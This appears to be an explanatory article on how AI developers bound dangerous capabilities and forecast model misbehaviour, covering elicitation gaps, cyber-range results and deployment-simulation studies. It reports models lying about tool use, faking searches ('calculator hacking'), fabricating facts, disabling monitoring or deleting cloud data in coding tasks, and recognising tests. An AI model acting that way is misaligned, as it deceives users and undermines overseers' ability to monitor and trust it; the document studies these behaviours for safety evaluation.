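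A margin helps less if the developer has made little effort to elicit the model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, but only seven of those nine commit to full elicitation, with Magic's and xAI's the exceptions. According to METR, these two also rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most of the others, so the gap between measured and best performance matters most for them.

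### Easier tasks that the model cannot do

Developers can rule out a dangerous capability without testing it directly, by showing that a model fails a task the capability seems to require. Similarly, a person who can't read a circuit diagram very likely can't design a radio. Under METR's template, the task must seem to be a prerequisite, so that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the dangerous capability too. The model must also fail the task "robustly", even after testers have fine-tuned the model, given it the best tools they can find and let several copies work together.

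Anthropic applied this approach to one of its thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Testing that directly would take months of realistic work, so Anthropic instead tests whether a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If it can't, Anthropic considers the higher threshold ruled out.

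Easier tasks are shorter and usually harmless, so testers can run many attempts and variations. But the list of prerequisites is based on how people learn and work, and a model may be weak at an early step and strong at a later one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never completed the exercise. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A human attacker might get through the office network unaided and then hand over to the model.

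A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Once a model can do the prerequisite tasks, this method no longer bounds what it can do. Anthropic's policy is then to start testing for the full threshold.

### Testing for the worst case

Testers can also try to make the model as dangerous as possible, then measure its capabilities. Anthropic's assessors assume that attackers may get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so they test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting.

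OpenAI went further in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and the company cannot recall it. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. The comparison is useful because it reduces the question to whether the new model is less capable than one already in use. But OpenAI had placed o3 below the threshold based on tests that had an elicitation gap too.

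Worst-case testing narrows the gap through more effort, but how much is enough depends on the attacker. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each simulated attack. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected further improvement beyond it. The score therefore depended partly on AISI's limit, which a government or a large criminal group could exceed.

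Repetition also favours the attacker. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, if the attempts are independent. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after ten failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

An attacker with a 26% chance of success per attempt would probably succeed within three attempts. Testers could lower the upper limit on that chance to 3% with about 100 runs if none succeeded, but only for the prompts and tools they used.

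### Treating the threshold as crossed

When none of this produces a convincing upper bound, a developer can act as if the model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy makes this the default. If assessors cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold, the company applies the safeguards for models above it.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These safeguards are meant to protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other attackers without the resources of a state. Anthropic had not determined that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was the threshold for concern. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this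 out as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before release, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that by launch the company had rated the model Critical and restricted its most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

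Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof, so poor elicitation no longer leads automatically to weak safeguards. However, Anthropic foresaw a substantial period in which it could neither demonstrate that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. During that period, users face restrictions that may be unnecessary, just as the invented varnish would have failed an 8 mg limit that it actually met.

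A more serious problem with treating a threshold as crossed is that the developer must then show that the model is below the next one. After applying ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. The ASL-4 threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and ruling that out required an upper bound on what the model could do. A developer can keep treating thresholds as crossed only while it has stronger safeguards to apply, and in 2025 Anthropic had not fully specified its ASL-4 safeguards.

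### How a bound ages

People can improve a released model's performance without changing the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released. One setting kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condensed old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardised setup to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason for a leaderboard, but a safety assessor has to consider whatever setup an attacker would choose.

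Developers also keep changing the model itself. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer one, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference alone could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would still show a gap at least that large in favour of the newer one almost one time in five. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

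Tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A model that scores 100% could be just good enough for the test or far better, and the next model can score no higher. Testers can make some room for improvement by using harder material. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included descriptions of the older ones. In either case, the new version will eventually become less useful too.

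A new model can also improve on the last one by more than a margin allows for. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness and that GPT-5.6 Sol, about three months later, scored 7.8%. A developer who expected the next model to gain the same number of points would have predicted about 15%, while one who expected the score to grow by the same multiple, about 18, would have predicted a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Both predictions were reasonable ways of extending the trend, but they were 85 points apart, so neither was much help in choosing a margin.

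AISI was similarly surprised by a result on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range, named Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, and to solve it, a model had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. AISI had planted a route to the goal in its earlier ranges but not in this one, so the model had to find its own.

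Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on 1 December:

| Model | Result | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. An assessor who relied on this range would have seen one model fail every run and the next succeed in every run, with no partial success as a warning.

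AISI measures progress partly by the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, counted in hours of a human expert's time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer who retests every six months would need a margin of 2^(6/8), or a factor of 1.7, under the first estimate and 2^(6/4.7), or 2.4, under the second. A developer who had chosen a factor of 2 in November would have had too little margin by February, without any change in its own models. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports.

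### From capability to harm

The Zero Energy result is a lower bound on what the two Astra models can do in that network, under conditions that were in some ways easier than real ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

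To cause harm with such a capability, an attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and then avoid or outpace its defenders, according to AISI researchers quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Uplift trials are meant to measure how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. In the version METR's template describes, people with technical training but no expertise in weapons carry out safe tasks that need skills similar to those used in weapons work. Testers compare the people who have the model's help with those who don't. METR mentions that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet using trials with novices and automated tests of the model on its own.

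Suppose that 20 people work with only the internet and 4 of them finish the task, while 9 of another 20 finish it with the model's help. The success rates are 20% and 45%, so the uplift is 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

25 ± 28 points, or from −3 to 53

A company could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. For a safety decision, however, the relevant figure is the upper end of the interval, which is an uplift of 53 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 16 and 34 points. That upper bound is much more useful, but recruiting and supervising ten times as many people takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the trial ends.

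The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI. Suppose a third group in the invented trial used last year's model and 40% finished. The new model's uplift would be 25 points over the internet alone but 5 points over last year's model. If each model were compared with the one before it, a series of models could each add 5 points and pass, while together raising the success rate from 20% to 60%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it is less useful for measuring the effect of releasing one more model when people already have others.

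Even a large, careful trial measures how well volunteers who would not commit the crime do on a substitute task. Real attackers might be more persistent or better at prompting, in which case the trial has its own elicitation gap. They might also give up at a step that the safe task left out. Total harm also depends on how many people try. If 10 people a year attempt some attack and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. If the model's help also leads 90 others to try, the number rises to 2. A trial that assigns people to a task cannot detect the increase in attempts, although Anthropic cites a possible increase in the number of people able to cause such damage as a reason for its weapons threshold.

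### Measurement or judgement

The argument for these bounds is strongest at the two extremes. A developer with a weak model can rule out expert-level abilities with little testing, because no plausible elicitation gap is large enough to hide them. If a model completes the dangerous task in every run, its developer knows that it has crossed the threshold, and better elicitation can only confirm this. Between the extremes, a precautionary rule lets the developer act before the evidence is complete. This worked for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level and applied that rating, which AISI's later results on Zero Energy supported. If OpenAI had waited for that test before applying the rating, it would have released the model under a lower one.

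However, much of what goes into the bounds is opinion. Anthropic's policy calls for a "compelling case" that the assessors have found the important threats, and for forecasts of later improvement that the company describes as informal. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the case is good enough, though they pass their decision and the feedback on it to the company's board. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because methods of assessing these risks are still developing. An engineer who puts a station's power at the 95th percentile also makes assumptions, but has stated how often the figure should be exceeded, so others can count how often it is. A developer who writes that a task is "robustly not doable" gives no such rate. The scores behind the statement may have a decimal place, which can make the conclusion look more exact than it is.

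The bounds are still useful despite this objection, but it affects how far people can rely on them. Near a threshold, the decision depends mainly on the developer's guess about the elicitation gap, and outsiders can judge that guess only if the developer publishes it separately from the score.

Developers could also replace part of the guess with a record of past gaps between each model's score before release and the best score anyone later obtained on the same test. If the gaps behave like independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next gap exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). With the three models in the ARC-AGI-3 table, a margin equal to the largest gap, 47.7 points, would have a 1 in 4 chance of being too small. Reducing this chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 models. Few tests would stay useful long enough to supply 19 comparisons (ARC-AGI-3 scores rose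 from below 1% to 100% in eight months), so developers would have to pool results from different tests and companies.

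## Forecasting misbehaviour and checking the forecast on real traffic

Propensities are easier to check after release than capabilities. If a company forecasts that a new model will lie about its work in 3 answers out of 1,000, the company can later count the lies in production traffic (the real conversations and tasks the deployed model handles). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a method in 2025 for forecasting very rare behaviour. OpenAI published one in June 2026 for behaviour common enough to show up in a large sample of conversations.

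### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may answer billions a day. If none of 1,000 test answers is harmful, the rule of three puts the rate below 3 in 1,000, which still allows up to three million harmful answers per billion.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary at random, so the same query may produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Researchers can estimate p by repeating the query many times. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word.

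Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n reaches:

P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

The worst of n queries should then have an elicitation probability of roughly Q(n). A test with 1,000 queries gives Q(100) and Q(1,000) but not Q(100,000), so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They first convert each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

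For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the tail quantile:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000 and the riskiest 0.1% a p of at least 1 in 1,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, so each further step multiplies it by three quarters:

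| Queries | log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% | Extrapolation |

Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from this curve. The worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries, which they forecast as Q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example, Q(n) reaches 10% at about 6.6 million queries, so one query in 6.6 million would produce the behaviour at least a tenth of the time. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n queries gets a single answer:

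1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing misbehaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determined its prediction for the extreme ones.

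| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

In the best-known result, 86% of misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true risk. Both the paper's introduction and Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, give this figure without specifying which of the three measures it refers to. For worst-query risk across all the sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5 orders, a factor of roughly 3,000.

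The forecasts are too low in a third of cases, compared with half for an unbiased method, so they tend to overestimate. A developer who used them as upper bounds would still be wrong in that third of cases. Adding a margin could reduce that share, but the margin would have to be large because the average error is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50.

The method did better on other tasks. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist being shut down, under many instructions from an imagined business customer. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, and about 24% were too low. In another, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, and counted those with useful instructions. The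 forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but they extrapolated less far.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. The test queries also came from the same source as the later queries used to check the forecast. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so a line fitted to their earlier attempts may not describe later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, when a developer could track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

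### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses real conversations instead of invented queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
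3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, label the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies to obtain the realised rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing search results. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and excluded users who do not share their data for model improvement, business customers, outside software that uses the models, and conversations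 with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what the models do.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes but too late to inform the decision to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the baseline figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

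### Direction and size of the changes

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a problem would get better or worse. OpenAI's existing method scores each model on difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts for 7. In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts showed no change because every model had a perfect score on extremism. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts for 16.

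The forecast rates were usually close as well, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Across 60 combinations of model and category, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

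Assuming no change is therefore the harder baseline to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat it, and the results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Some of the rates show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
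|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, which someone relying on GPT-5.2's record would have missed. But the forecast also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and it rose instead. Errors like this in common categories cancelled out the gains elsewhere.

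Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Selecting these categories favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption was by definition off by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The simulation was closer in three of the other nine categories.

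### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had forecast a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

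Chance cannot explain the gap between the forecast and the realised rate. A forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three cases in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, while the realised rate would have produced about 70.

The error could have come from the test environment, if the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT, or from the traffic, if people used GPT-5.4 for different things than GPT-5.2. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A difference between this replay and the real rate must come from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. A difference between the replay of GPT-5.4's conversations and the replay of GPT-5.2's must come from the traffic. Multiplied together, the two ratios give the whole error:

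realised / forecast = environment ratio × traffic ratio

If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in traffic therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment explains at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so this difference could plausibly affect it.

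A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 had a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4. The same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content somewhat worse.

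OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends this approach by comparing one simulation with another to forecast changes. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI did not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the old forecasts with the new measurements. A company that changes its method can avoid this by keeping the old version until it has checked the forecasts made with it.

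### From a point forecast to an upper bound

Williams and colleagues made point forecasts, so a forecast that turned out too low was not a failure in itself. Of the 20 for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was exact to the decimal place. Someone who wanted upper bounds would have had to multiply them all by some factor:

| Forecasts multiplied by | Categories in which the bound held | Median ratio of bound to realised rate |
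|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 21 | 20 | 18 |

A factor of 4 covers everything except calculator hacking, and covering that as well takes a factor of 21.

Multiplying the forecasts by a safety factor makes the bounds too high for categories that were already forecast accurately. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 1,000 per 100,000 on replies that falsely claim to have completed a task. The forecast was 281 and the realised rate 259, so the model was well within the limit. With a factor of 4, the bound is 1,125, and the company would have held back an acceptable model. With a factor of 21, it is 5,905. The same factor would put the bound for lying about tools at 4,162, so the realised rate of 207 could have risen twentyfold without exceeding it.

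These factors also come from the results they are supposed to cover, so the next release may need larger ones. If the ratios of realised to forecast rate are independent draws, as assumed above for elicitation gaps, the next ratio has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the largest of these 20 and a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding the second largest. With another 20 categories, a developer should expect up to two bounds to fail using a factor of 4, and about one using a factor of 21. The earlier releases support this caution, since the rate of help with violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2 was 24.9 per 100,000, almost exactly four times the forecast of 6.2.

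A simpler bound, multiplying GPT-5.2's real rates by 6, would have covered GPT-5.4's rates in all 20 categories, because calculator hacking was already fairly common in GPT-5.2. A developer could also take the higher of the forecast and the old rate and multiply it by 4. This rule would have covered all 20 categories, and all 18 of the published forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It works because the old rate tends to be too low when a behaviour suddenly becomes more common, as lying about tools did, while the forecast tends to be too low when the simulation fails to reproduce a behaviour. But the old rate is no help with a kind of misbehaviour that first appears in the new model, as calculator hacking did in GPT-5.1.

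### Whether the model recognises a replay

A forecast would be misleading if the model behaved better in the simulation because it recognised that it was being tested. Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 for this in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read whole conversations and decide whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

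| | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Standard tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.8–76% |

The standard tests included coding problems, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. The model recognised them mostly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, largely those in which people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

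Replayed conversations therefore look much less like tests than standard evaluations do. This doesn't prove that a model comparing a replay with the original couldn't tell which was which. OpenAI has applied that stricter criterion to its coding agents.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues instead use another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned.

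They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same step and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

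Later results were worse, with a share of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had also switched to a newer judge model, which may be better at spotting differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 53% reduction, but the true figure could be anywhere between about 30% and 70% when allowing for chance alone.

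However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Williams and colleagues found no such increase in replayed chats with GPT-5.2. But according to the system card, reasoning about grading or oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the model behaved better only because it suspected a test, but the filter can't remove awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

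OpenAI has had one partial success in checking a forecast for agents. It used a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 during coding work inside the company. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal traffic showed an increase of similar size.

### Rare events, new uses and shared graders

A simulation can only find failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A model that answers a billion messages a day could still produce 5,000 failures daily of a kind that the simulation would probably miss. Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. They cite Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method as related work. A developer could apply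 that method to replayed conversations by sampling many replies to the riskiest ones.

Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones. The automated search would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but Williams and colleagues ran it afterwards, and calculator hacking is their only example of such a discovery. For GPT-5.4 they searched about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kinds, and concluded that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. But the conclusion holds only if the search detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one success with a fairly common kind is weak evidence for that.

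People also find new uses for a new model. Replayed conversations contain only requests that people made to the old model, so they may omit tasks that only the new model can do. Changes in traffic had a modest effect in this study, but all four models belonged to one series. The method also covers only the next reply, not how a user might respond to it, although early trials with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts.

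The realised rate also depends on when it is measured. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model arrived. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from one to three weeks after its release. A bound that held in those two weeks might have failed in a later month, so a company that publishes a bound should specify the period it covers.

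Finally, the same graders produce the forecast and the realised rate, so comparing the two can miss errors that affect both. If a grader misses half of all lies and finds 100 lies per 100,000 in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast looks perfect, but the true rate is 200 per 100,000. The dose coefficients used around Sellafield have the same weakness. For several kinds of deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning. If a new model reasons less openly, both rates will fall even if it deceives people as often as before. Checking a sample of replies by other means would reveal some of these errors, but not harm that happens outside the conversation.

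### Audits with public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting their conversations be published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had recent OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

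The forecasts were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. In the main study, WildChat forecasts for three models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. On WildChat data, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the realised rate, a factor of 11. An outsider who wanted an upper bound that holds about 95% of the time could therefore multiply a WildChat forecast by 11.

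That factor would be too small for some of the categories that matter most for agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work. The errors were about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. WildChat contains little agent work. Users wrote at most two messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

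Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, across the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model and may share that bias.

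## How risk estimates are revised after release

OpenAI could tell that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong because it had forecast a rate and could count the real cases. Estimates of catastrophic risk are rarely stated as rates. Anthropic uses words such as "very low" and supports each rating with a long argument, so later findings count against a rating mainly by undermining a step of that argument. The company published two reports with ratings of this kind in 2026, and it corrected the February report in the August one.

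### The February argument

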